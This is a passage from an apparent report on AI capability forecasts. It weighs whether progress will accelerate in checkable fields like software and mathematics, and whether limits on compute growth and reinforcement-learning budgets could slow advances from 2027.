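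Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility in their model, where AI can keep getting better at optimising algorithms without a matching acceleration in the abilities that matter to the wider economy. They expect acceleration first in software, mathematics and similar fields where computers can check results. Tadepalli's objection would be much weaker if models trained mainly on tasks that computers can check also began to improve rapidly at work that is hard to check, such as designing useful evaluations. If models instead fell further behind on that work while AI research sped up, the AI Futures Project's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI would look much too early.

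### Could progress slow from 2027?

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, as growth in computing power meets limits. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar forecast for reinforcement learning. If a developer quadruples its training budget every year and raises the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, computing power for reinforcement learning grows about 28-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that growth falls to fourfold a year. If reinforcement learning drove much of the progress since 2024, progress should then slow, even though the budget still quadruples every year.

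The budget may not keep growing that fast either. Chips, electricity and money limit how much computing power a developer can add. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, but they still forecast rapid progress because they think AI labour will make up for this. Ord's expectation depends on AI labour not fully making up for it. If growth in training compute slowed during 2027 and the frontier still rose by 14 points or more, that would count against his expectation. A slower rise would support it only if developers were still trying to go as fast as they could, because a deliberate pause would also slow the frontier.
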